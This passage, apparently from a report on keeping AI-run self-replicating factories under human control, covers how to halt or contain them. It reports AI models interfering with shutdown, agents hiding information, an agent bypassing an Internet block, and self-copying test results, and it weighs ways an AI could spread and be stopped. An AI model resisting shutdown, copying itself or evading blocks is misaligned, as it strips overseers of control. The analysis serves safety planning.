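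Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that these results came from ambiguous instructions. Palisade had asked the models to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, covered more models and reported that some interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials under certain conditions, even when explicitly told not to. It also found that the rate depended heavily on the wording and position of the instructions.

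The critics have a good case that o3's behaviour did not show a desire to survive. The distinction matters less to crews at a factory, because a controller that blocks a shutdown to finish its work is just as hard to stop as one that wants to survive. Von Tiesenhausen's controller, with its overriding duty to keep the factory running, would face much the same conflict as the models in the experiment. The criticism suggests that owners should state clearly that a stop order outranks production, and test whether the controller obeys.

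The Hugging Face attack has prompted a similar disagreement. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators, called it a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. If the reader is right, better instructions might prevent some incidents, but resistance could still help a controller meet a demanding production target.

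### Tests of self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves across the Internet. It divides the job into getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up its neural network), getting money or computing power, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping control of those computers. The institute built 20 groups of tests, most of which use simulated versions of outside services, and tested seven leading models.

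The best model scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when the institute used only the hardest versions of the tests. The score counts a success if at least one of ten attempts works, so a model that succeeds about once in 15 attempts would reach 50 per cent. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They persuaded some simulated people to give them money, but failed every version of a test that required faking an identity check. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

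The UK AI Security Institute reports that AI models' success rate on its self-copying tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Its results cover models released up to October 2025, so newer ones may do better. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's caveat that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggle to get into new computers and stay there. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also stresses that the tests are controlled and do not assess present real-world risks.

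A model that can do each step of a job may still fail at the whole job. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. But a low success rate protects people only if something also limits the number of attempts, and a controller might make many. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, it would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

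The institute's *RepliBench* cites experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their own weights, and suggests that lack of ability may be a greater barrier than lack of motive. Its later trends report says there is no evidence yet of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Both can be true, because the experimenters had set up situations in which copying would serve a goal. An AI running a factory that faces closure might be in such a situation without anyone arranging it.

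### Decide what to stop first

Software can spread far faster than factories. Suppose a controller's files take up one terabyte and its network connection carries one gigabit per second. Making a copy would then take about 2.2 hours. If every copy can make another at that speed, and there are enough suitable computers, one controller will become more than a thousand in a day. To shrink this population by deleting copies one at a time, crews would need a removal rate above 0.31 per hour, almost 4,000 times the rate they would need for factories that double every year.

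Crews therefore have to stop the copying itself by disconnecting or switching off computers. They cannot be sure of finding every stored copy, but a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it. Even a thousand running copies cannot make a machine without equipment. What happens next depends on which parts of the system are left.

| What survives | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Factories that each have a controller | They keep building, perhaps less efficiently |
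| Factories without any controller | They stop until someone installs new software |
| A running controller without factories | It can build only if it gains the use of other equipment |
| Stored copies alone | Nothing, until someone supplies a computer and a factory |

If the controller is still confined to known computers, crews should isolate those computers first. Over the next week, 100 factories with a one-year doubling time would add about one factory and 1,900 drones. These would be a nuisance, but crews could find them. If crews instead spent that week closing factories and left the controller online, it could copy itself to places they might never find.

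If copies of the AI have already escaped, crews should close the factories before chasing the copies. The factories would multiply during the chase, and the crews could not tell when they had found every copy. Closing the factories would take away the controller's means of building more. The exception is a controller that is attacking hospitals or power networks, because its computers would then be an urgent danger too.

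Crews will often not know whether any copies of the AI have escaped. In that case, they should plan the operation on systems the AI cannot read, then isolate the computers and cut the factories' power at the same moment, so that it has no time to send out copies.

In von Tiesenhausen's design, the parent factory's computer directs the construction of each copy, but a finished copy has its own controller. Shutting down the first factory would therefore halt its unfinished copies and leave the finished ones running. A single solar plant with chemical storage powers every factory and the copies under construction, so cutting the lines from the plant and its store would stop them all, whatever their controllers did. Freitas and Gilbreath make the same point by comparing machines with living things, which generate energy in every cell and so have no single supply to cut.

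A surviving controller makes it harder to finish the campaign. Suppose that it gets a new factory started s times a year on average, by hiring people or taking over an ordinary plant. The number of factories then changes at the rate

dF/dt = s + (r − h)F

where r is the growth rate and h the removal rate, as before. If h is greater than r, the number no longer falls to zero but settles, on average, at

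s / (h − r)

With a one-year doubling time and one new start every two years, a removal rate of 1 a year leaves an average of 1.6 factories. A removal rate of 2 a year reduces this to 0.4, so there would often be none, but the crews could never disband. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses protecting important infrastructure so well that a hostile AI could not take it over. Doing this for ordinary factories would lower s, the rate of new starts.

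### Halt an AI that has spread across many computers

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three options the United States might use by itself, at short notice, against an AI that threatened humanity and had spread around the world: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the Internet, and releasing software to fight the AI. The paper, written for the research organisation RAND, assumes that the AI can function without people to maintain it.

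A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires on the ground. At its peak, the pulse can induce about 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, and nobody can predict how much equipment in real buildings would fail. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them.

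The harm could outweigh the benefit. The pulses would damage the power and communications systems that people would need to fight the AI, while shielded robots or stored copies of the AI might survive. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success would ever be met at once. Self-replicating factories would be especially poor targets if they had metal walls and their own power.

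Shutting down the Internet would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for the copies to work together. It would also disrupt banking, public safety and the control of essential services. The Internet has few central points that anyone could switch off, as the table shows.

| Part of the Internet | What stands in the way of a shutdown | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between large networks | Most of the main operators are probably outside the United States | Use smaller or private networks |
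| The directory that turns names into addresses | 12 organisations run its central servers, with nearly 2,000 copies worldwide | Use numerical addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, including planned ones | Use satellites and private links |

The directory is probably the easiest of these to shut down, since nine of the twelve organisations have their headquarters in the United States. But people need names much more than software does, so shutting it down might hinder the crews more than the AI. Disabling 10 to 20 of the largest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic without cutting off every route. None of these measures would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied, and crews would have to do that without the Internet.

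The third option is to release other software. One kind, which a colleague of Vermeer's calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs. Another would find the AI's copies and delete them. This second kind could have whole data centres to run on, while the AI might have only the computers it could break into. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them. A program independent enough to beat a hostile AI might also escape control, and restricting it strongly might make it lose.

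The NASA team considered a physical version of the same idea, in which predator machines would find unwanted replicators and take them apart. The team thought that a steadily growing number of predators could control an exponentially growing population if they destroyed replicators much faster than the replicators reproduced. This is true only if the predators start early enough, because removal capacity that grows by the same amount each year will eventually fall behind a population that keeps doubling.

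Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should therefore focus on prevention and agree in advance on a joint response. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, but expects them to be an important part of any response. Local measures are better suited to self-replicating production, because factories and large data centres have fixed sites that crews can disconnect one by one. Closing the factories would also end the growth in machines without damaging electronics worldwide.

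Governments would first have to agree on who or what was controlling the factories. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A sudden growth in drone factories could cause the same uncertainty, since a foreign government might be directing the AI or might have lost control of it. If the number of factories doubled each year, it would grow by about 6 per cent during each month spent finding out.

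### How long dependence on people offers protection

Some people argue that humans will remain able to stop an AI because it physically depends on them. The argument is strong in 2026, because people still do essential work in robot factories and chip plants, run the power stations and repair the data centres. If an AI's processors last five years on average and nobody replaces them, half will fail within about three and a half years. People could stop the AI much sooner by cutting off its electricity.

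The opposing argument is that automating production will end this protection. Vermeer's scenario begins after that has happened. The robots in a complete self-replicating system could repair the power supply as well as the factory. Even before then, an AI might pay people to help it or deceive them into doing so. The models that persuaded simulated people to hand over money are weak evidence of this. Workers might not know that an AI was directing their employer, and those who did know might depend on what the factory made.

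The first argument describes present industry correctly, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for a system close to full automation. Withdrawing workers stops production only if the factory fails before the controller can replace them. Suppose a factory can run for three weeks without its technicians. A walkout will stop it if robots need six months to learn the technicians' jobs, but not if a software update can teach them in three days. An owner could measure how long production lasts without the technicians by keeping them away for a trial period. The time the robots need to learn the jobs is harder to measure and could shrink suddenly, so the owner would need to reassess it whenever the robots received new software.

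## Secure the authority to close production that people depend on

Crews may be able to close every factory but lack permission to do it. If people get their food, medicines or wages from the factories, many will oppose a closure, and a government that orders one might do more harm than the machines. Nobody has yet had to order the closure of a self-replicating system, so the evidence comes from a 1980 engineering study, a short story, a thought experiment, an economic argument, and laws and company decisions as they stood in 2026.

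### How dependence builds up

Freitas and Gilbreath report that the NASA team, before considering hidden switches, asked whether Americans could unplug all their computers, or the Social Security Administration, which pays the country's state pensions. The team judged that abandoning a widely adopted technology is difficult or impossible, and often unwise. It wrote that reversing the industrial revolution, which many people might like to do, would kill hundreds of millions of people.

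Dependence grows mainly because the old suppliers disappear. When automated factories undercut an ordinary manufacturer, it closes, its workers retire or find other jobs, and its own suppliers stop making the parts it used. In the first year, a government could close the automated factories and customers would go back to the old suppliers, but ten years later there might be no old suppliers left. The team therefore wanted people to study how to keep such machines beneficial before adopting them widely.

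### "Autofac": a network that nobody can tell to stop

Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955) begins five years after a world war. A network of automatic factories, built to withstand the fighting, still decides what food and goods the survivors need and delivers them by driverless truck. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, the characters explain that an Institute of Applied Cybernetics used to direct the network, but since the war nobody can tell the factories that the fighting is over and people are ready to take charge again. Each factory keeps to its own district, but the network as a whole has no limit and has already used up half a dozen minerals.

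Three men try to get a response from the network. They destroy a delivery, but the truck radios its factory and unloads an identical replacement. Next they pretend to be disgusted by the milk, and receive a checklist for complaints. In the blank space they write that the product is "thoroughly pizzled", a meaningless phrase, and the factory sends a humanoid machine to collect more information. The machine can talk but cannot think in concepts, so they fail to persuade it to shut the network down.

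Finally the men provoke neighbouring factories into a war over scarce materials. They later explore a ruined factory and find a hidden level still working and sending out metal seeds, each equipped to build a miniature factory.

The story is fiction and cannot show what a real system would do, but its network has a weakness that designers could easily overlook. The network handles complaints about milk, but it accepts an order to stop only from an institute whose messages no longer reach it. A real system's owners might also go bankrupt or lose their passwords. Governments should therefore know in advance who may order a closure if the owner is gone, and how that person would prove their authority to the controller.

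### The production web

Dick's survivors inherited their factories from a war. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how ordinary business could produce a similar result.

His story starts with software that studies a company's finances and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work. Companies that use it negotiate faster, so their competitors have to adopt it or fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it. It is then a self-replicating production system,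 although no single company could replicate alone.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what the companies are trying to achieve. Each seems to maximise production, but its actual goals are encoded in a large neural network that its makers trained to get good business results. In one version of the story, the companies also stop using banks and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. It is also hard to take the companies to court, because American competition law focuses on harm to consumers and the goods are cheap and plentiful.

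In another version, regulators do better because banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries require less reporting, attract the companies and prosper, and the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments cannot find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Later the companies no longer need human customers, and their production uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

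Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues no matter which person, company or machine carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Closing a single company in the web would likewise achieve little, because its competitors would take over its contracts. But persuading the whole group to change its plans can be easier than holding back one member, and the same may be true of the companies.

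His fastest version adds factories that build factories. Each takes six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so their number would double about every nine hours, or faster. This is not credible for ordinary industrial machinery, because Binder's shortest doubling time for an advanced solar power system was about ten days. However, people in this version come to depend on the production earlier, and that does not require such fast growth. During the first year, automated organisations build free houses, reaching 100,000 a day, and give many homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

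### Objections to the production web

A reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes businesses always adopt the most efficient method, when large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may rebel. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could answer most of this objection. Slower adoption would give governments more time to act, but it would not remove the pressure on each company to automate.

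The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano made the deeper objection that the companies' AI systems fail in an ordinary way, by not doing what their owners want. Christiano asked why an automated chief executive that served its shareholders would not explain the danger to the board.

Critch replied that obedience is a matter of degree. In his example, the board at first meets the automated executive regularly to correct its decisions. These meetings slow the company, so the board tells the executive to act without them, even after the executive warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content day to day while drifting from what they want is a central example of the failure he meant.

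Their dispute is largely about which research would help most. It matters less for a closure, because the companies' customers would still need their goods and resist a closure even if solving Christiano's problem stopped the machines from resisting.

Christiano also doubted that competition eliminates cautious owners quickly. He estimated that if one owner saved 95 per cent of their income while everyone else saved 99 per cent, that owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his point. Critch replied that the advantage might come from faster business practices, adopted in steps too small to alarm a regulator until rivals had to copy them all. Neither offered measurements, and the calculation about saving does not show how much an owner would gain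 by removing human checks.

### Competition and restraint

Binder applies the argument about competition to governments. If one American state bans automated factories, a neighbouring state gets the investment. If the United States gives them up and China does not, China soon has a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. Countries would also remain tempted to allow the factories, because one that did would be vastly richer within a few years.

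If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival will have four times the rival's production. Partial restraint also puts a country behind. By Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months, so it grows eightfold in five years while a rival that doubles yearly grows 32-fold. In an interview for Forethought, he argued that competition makes such restraint unstable.

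Binder also warns that a state with automated factories and weapons might no longer need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. That need has given citizens some hold over their governments. Without it, a state could ignore its people, as an oil state can, and citizens who wanted the factories closed would have little to bargain with.

He shows that one country would struggle to sustain restraint alone, but countries can also act together. Another commenter on Critch's post pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output, and a larger share of its AI and computing. These powers already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers told them honestly about the danger, they could force a slowdown, accept large losses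 and still stay ahead of smaller countries. The commenter accepted that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a precedent for an agreement among commercial rivals. It phased out the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, although refrigerators and air conditioners around the world used them. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which reduced the reward for refusing to join. It gave poorer countries extra time to comply, and later allowed continued production for essential uses such as asthma inhalers while manufacturers developed substitutes. CFCs were easier to give up than automated factories would be, since they brought no military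 advantage and substitutes were already in development.

Governments have also restricted replicators before anyone depended on them. Freitas and Merkle quote an account of American restrictions on genetically engineered microbes, including one that ate spilled oil. The restrictions delayed the cleanup of polluted sites by a few years, until scientists developed better microbes without genetic engineering. Freitas and Merkle want a similar ban, with national and international penalties, on any self-replicating machine that is not inherently safe.

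An agreement would also have time to work if growth were slow. A country that cheated with one hidden factory would need about seven years to have 100 if the number doubled every year. If it doubled every month, the country would need only about seven months, and the other countries would have to detect the cheating almost at once.

### Who could order a closure in 2026

Existing laws cover parts of a self-replicating system, but most were written for other purposes. The table compares some of the powers that might apply.

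| Target | Existing power | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Household robots in the United States | The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall after a hearing | Robots made only for industry are outside its remit |
| American factories | The Labor Department can ask a court to halt work that puts employees in imminent danger | A factory may have no employees |
| British factories | Emergency regulations can permit officials to confiscate or destroy property | Regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones |
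| AI models in the European Union | The European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Copies may already be running in factories |
| Large electricity users in Texas | The grid operator can have new users of 75 megawatts or more cut back in a shortage | Most factories are smaller, and some make their own power |

A product recall is a poor tool for closing production because it can remove robots from homes, but the factory that made them is not a product on sale. Workplace safety law applies to factories, but it protects employees, and a more automated factory has fewer of them. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a court order issued without notice to the employer also lasts at most five days.

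An American president could not close the factories simply by declaring that the country needed them closed. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so. Truman wanted to keep the mills open, but a president would also need legal authority to close factories. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 provides that authority when the threat comes largely from abroad and a foreign party has an interest in the property. A president might use it to stop imports of gearboxes or chips, but it would be little use against American factories with American owners and suppliers.

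Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 comes closer to providing this authority. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, ministers can make regulations allowing officials to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days. They must also be proportionate to the emergency, which would be hard to show if closing the factories cut off essential supplies.

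The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would help most before the model reached the factories, because a later recall would depend on each factory's owner deleting a file that is easy to copy. Binder reports that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, because of the model's hacking abilities. Export controls limit foreign access, so they would not stop a model from running an American factory.

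Electricity gives authorities more direct control over both factories and data centres. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, which delays new sites but does not switch off those already connected. Senate Bill 6 of 2025 lets Texas reduce the electricity large users draw, including at running sites, but lawmakers wrote it to protect the grid. Even the 100 factories in the earlier electricity example would together draw only 46 megawatts, well below the law's threshold for a single site.

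Only the British act could plausibly cover the factories, machines, computers and power supply together. Elsewhere, officials would have to combine several powers or wait for a new law. Legislatures could decide beforehand who may order a closure, what evidence they need and who compensates the owners.

### What the voluntary pauses of 2026 stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work in 2026 without needing a new law. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covers the first of OpenAI's training pauses after the July attack, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the company resumed its largest training run. Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

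| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trial-and-error training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No end date, announced by 25 September |

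Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the September pause to an incident five days earlier, when an agent in training bypassed a block on Internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

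These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work within days when it controls the computers and wants to stop. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could close production the public relies on. The August pauses affected training and testing, so customers could keep using existing models. The companies also chose what to stop and when to resume, and no outside authority could enforce the pauses.

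Five days would be a quick response to factories that double yearly, but 100 factories that double monthly would add about 12 more in that time.

### Close everything at once or in stages

A government with the necessary authority must still decide how fast to use it. Closing every factory at once ends growth soonest and gives the owners the least time to hide equipment, but it cuts off every customer. Closing them in stages protects customers but leaves some factories running in the meantime.

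The choice is easier if crews can stop replication without stopping production, as in von Tiesenhausen's design, because customers lose little at first. Crews can stop replication everywhere on the first day, then close the factories that make nothing essential, and close the others as new suppliers take over. Inspectors would have to watch the remaining factories until they close.

If the same machines do both and crews cannot separate the two jobs, the doubling time determines how long a government can wait. Suppose that 20 of the 100 factories make essential goods and that ordinary manufacturers need 18 months to replace them. Crews disable the other 80 in about a month and dismantle them within a year. The table shows what happens if the 20 keep replicating and crews can dismantle 100 factories a year.

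| Doubling time | Essential factories after 18 months | Most factories the crews can eliminate | Latest time to start on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 28 | 433 | 13 years |
| 1 year | 57 | 144 | 2.9 years |
| 6 months | 160 | 72 | 11 months |
| 1 month | More than 5 million, if materials last | 12 | Already too late |

With a one-year doubling time, the government can wait for the new suppliers with more than a year to spare. With a six-month doubling time, waiting 18 months for them would make the campaign fail, so crews would have to start before the replacements were ready. With a one-month doubling time, crews would need to disable all the factories immediately, because even 20 are too many to dismantle one by one. A controller that resists shutdown is another reason to close all the factories at once, since a staged closure would give it time to prepare.

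Stockpiles can make an immediate closure bearable. If replacement output rises steadily from nothing to the full amount over 18 months, the total shortfall equals nine months of normal supply. A government that had stored that much could close all 20 factories on the first day without shortages. With only three months' supply stored, people would have an average of about two-thirds of the normal amount over the 18 months. That might be tolerable for furniture but not for insulin, and a service such as water treatment can't be stored at all.

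A staged closure also needs authority that lasts until the closure is complete. British emergency regulations would need about 18 renewals to cover 18 months, and owners and customers could campaign against each one. Officials could reduce this risk by fixing the closing dates at the start and allowing an extension only for a named product that still had no other supplier.

Postponing the whole decision makes the goods harder to replace. In Binder's example of an economy that reinvests half its output, the supply of goods to people doubles every 20 months. A government that waited five years would have to replace eight times as much, possibly after most of the old manufacturers had closed.

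## Build limits into the system before it is started

Limits are easiest to impose before anyone depends on the factories, while designers can still choose what a system must import, how many copies it may make and when it must stop. Nobody has tried these safeguards on a self-replicating factory, so the evidence comes from proposals, experiments on bacteria and calculations for hypothetical systems.

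The best-known list of safeguards, the Foresight Guidelines, grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing organised the workshop, following the example of biologists who had adopted rules for their own work on genetic engineering in the 1970s. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped to draft the guidelines, reprint the 2000 version. Its first development principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines are for molecule-sized machines, but most of them would apply equally well to factories.

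The Guidelines are voluntary. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) rewrote them as scorecards on which companies, researchers and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5. He suggests that insurance requirements and random inspections might later give the Guidelines more force. He concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls. These controls therefore protect better against accidents and careless owners than against someone who wants an unlimited system.

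### An input that does not exist in nature

Designers can make every factory depend on a fuel or part that only an outside supplier can make. Imports that also occur in nature, such as salt, give weaker control because the system might collect them itself. An artificial input has to come from the supplier, a stockpile, or a factory that has gained the ability to make it.

The best input to control would spoil quickly, and the factories would need it both to run and to replicate. Suppose their bearings need a special lubricant that lasts 90 days. If deliveries stop, 100 factories that double every year can add about 19 more before all of them seize up. If the factories needed the lubricant only to build copies, the existing ones could keep making drones after deliveries stopped.

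The drawback is that the supplier has to expand as fast as the factories do, and a fault at its plant stops them all. A second supplier would reduce that risk but would also give anyone trying to evade control another source. The safeguard fails if the system finds a substitute. A good laboratory could probably identify a lubricant from a sample, so designers should prefer an input that is hard to make even for someone who knows what it is, such as an advanced chip.

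### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

Biologists have built this kind of dependence into living cells and measured how often it fails. Two teams that published in *Nature* in 2015 used a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* in which one three-letter "word" of the genetic code no longer had a use. They made the word stand for an amino acid that does not occur in nature. Amino acids are the units that make up proteins. The teams then put the word into genes the bacterium needs to live, so it could not make working versions of the proteins those genes encode without the synthetic amino acid.

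In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, Mandell and colleagues used computers to redesign essential enzymes to depend on the synthetic amino acid. Their best strain produced no detectable escapes, which put the rate below about two per trillion cells. In *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, Rovner and colleagues altered three essential genes. They found no escapes among about 100 billion cells after 7 days on plates or 20 days in liquid. American guidelines had accepted one escape per 100 million cells.

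Kunjapur and colleagues (2021) later tested whether the dependence would last by growing a strain of this type for 100 days while gradually reducing its supply of the synthetic amino acid. None of the three populations escaped the dependence, but all evolved to grow normally on a tenth of the original concentration. Nyerges and colleagues (2023) found a weakness in a related safeguard. Researchers had hoped that bacteria with altered genetic codes would resist viruses because the cells lacked some of the equipment for reading ordinary genes, but some viruses carry the missing equipment with them.

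These escape rates do not apply to machines. A rate of two escapes per trillion would put the chance that any of 2,000 factories escapes at about one in 250 million, which is far too low. Bacteria escape through random mutations, which are extremely unlikely to undo several changes at once. A factory has machine tools and a controller that can search for a substitute, and once one controller finds it, the others can receive it as a software update. Nobody could test machines on the same scale as bacteria. If 20 test factories all failed to escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

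The methods are more useful than the numbers. Strains with several altered genes escaped less often than strains with one, so a factory should have several unrelated dependencies. The 2021 result also suggests a risk for an embargo. If factories adapted to run on a tenth of the usual supply, smugglers would need to deliver only a tenth as much.

### Instructions broadcast from outside

Factories can also depend on outside information. In a broadcast architecture, the machines hold no blueprint and carry out each step as a transmitter sends it. Freitas and Merkle compare this with a cell, where the nucleus sends out messenger molecules and the equipment that makes proteins works from them. In an experiment they cite, researchers blocked the messenger for one protein and cut its production by 98 per cent.

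Freitas and Merkle also describe a design that combines broadcasting with artificial inputs. Tiny robotic arms on two surfaces assemble more arms, so their number doubles repeatedly until the surfaces are full. Freitas and Merkle call the system very safe because the arms depend on outside sources for manufactured parts, power and control signals.

A system controlled by a broadcast signal should shut down whenever the signal stops. This is safer than relying on an order to stop, which may never arrive. The rules of BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting competition, for example, require a robot to shut off its motors and weapons within one second of losing contact.

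At ten million bits per second, transmitting the complete description of NASA's lunar factory would take only about seven and a half hours. Interruptions would be a bigger problem, because a factory without a signal makes nothing. Owners would therefore be tempted to let the machines store a few days' instructions, and then a few months'.

The safeguard fails if anyone records the whole broadcast, because the recording is a blueprint. It also depends on how much the machines can work out for themselves. Freitas and Merkle expect concrete instructions to be safer than abstract ones. A machine that needs commands such as "move the arm three millimetres to the left" can't continue without the signal, but a capable controller might need to receive "build another factory" only once. Broadcasting would therefore restrict simple machines much more than factories run by an advanced AI.

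### A cap on generations

The NASA team's report, in the part titled *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), suggests putting a cutoff command in the instructions that each factory passes on. Every generation marks one off, and replication ends at the last. Suppose that every unit makes two copies and then stops, and that the cap is ten generations. Counting the original seed, the total can never exceed

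1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 units

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a physical counter modeled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres shorten each time a human cell divides, and the cell stops dividing after about 50 rounds. Ellery's machine would have a tail of blank memory cells attached to its instructions. Before each round of copying, it would remove one memory cell from its own tail and give its offspring the shortened tail. Removing a memory cell physically is more reliable than lowering a number in software. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery describes a copier that starts one position further along each time. A machine that kept copying after its tail was gone would then start losing real instructions.

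Ellery lets parents go on reproducing alongside their offspring, so his populations are larger. If each machine makes r copies per generation, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)ⁱ

If every machine makes two copies in each generation, ten generations give 59,049 machines, compared with 2,047 if each machine makes only two copies in its lifetime. A cap therefore has to limit both the number of generations and the number of copies each machine may make in its lifetime. Ellery gives a total of 424 billion machines after 24 generations, but his formula gives 282 billion. The larger number comes from adding up the populations at every generation, which counts surviving machines repeatedly.

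Ellery would build the memory from small magnetic rings, like those in the Apollo spacecraft's computers, because a lunar factory could make them from local materials. This memory holds only about a million bits per cubic metre, so the blueprint for NASA's factory would fill 272,000 cubic metres. A factory that complex could use magnetic rings for the counter but would need denser memory for the blueprint, and someone might then be able to separate the two.

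A machine that makes one copy per round needs only its tail as a counter. Making two copies per round requires a second counter, and if that fails, the machine may go on making copies without shortening its tail again, which Ellery compares to cancer. The second counter may not be worth the risk, because making two copies per round can be slower. By Ellery's figures, reaching a population of 1.5 million takes 13 generations with two copies per round, or 20 to 21 with one. If each machine builds its copies one after the other and all the machines in a generation start together, the 13 generations take 26 building periods, compared with 20 to 21 for the simpler design.

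As a backup, Ellery would store a computer virus that disables the machine's neural networks if the machine begins a third copy in one round. The virus would make each network output only its own settings. However, the virus relies on the same counter to detect the third copy, so a fault that stopped the counter might also stop the virus from starting.

Counters do fail in nature. Ellery reports that 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. Most of the remaining tumours lengthen the caps by copying them from one chromosome to another.

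A single machine that loses its counter and passes the defect on to its copies can restore unlimited growth. The table shows how reliable the counter must be to keep the chance of this below 1 per cent if each machine makes two copies.

| Generations allowed | Most units from one seed | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 127 | 1 copy in 12,500 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 1 copy in 204,000 |
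| 13 | 16,383 | 1 copy in 1.6 million |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 1 copy in 209 million |

Two independent counters would help. If each counter fails in one copy in a thousand, a system with one counter has an 87 per cent chance that at least one unit escapes the cap within ten generations. With two, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Most of this remaining risk comes from units that lose one counter and pass the defect to their descendants, which then have only one working counter. If both counters had to fail in the same copy, the chance would be only 0.2 per cent. Each factory should therefore test both counters in a new copy before switching it on, and scrap the copy if either is missing.

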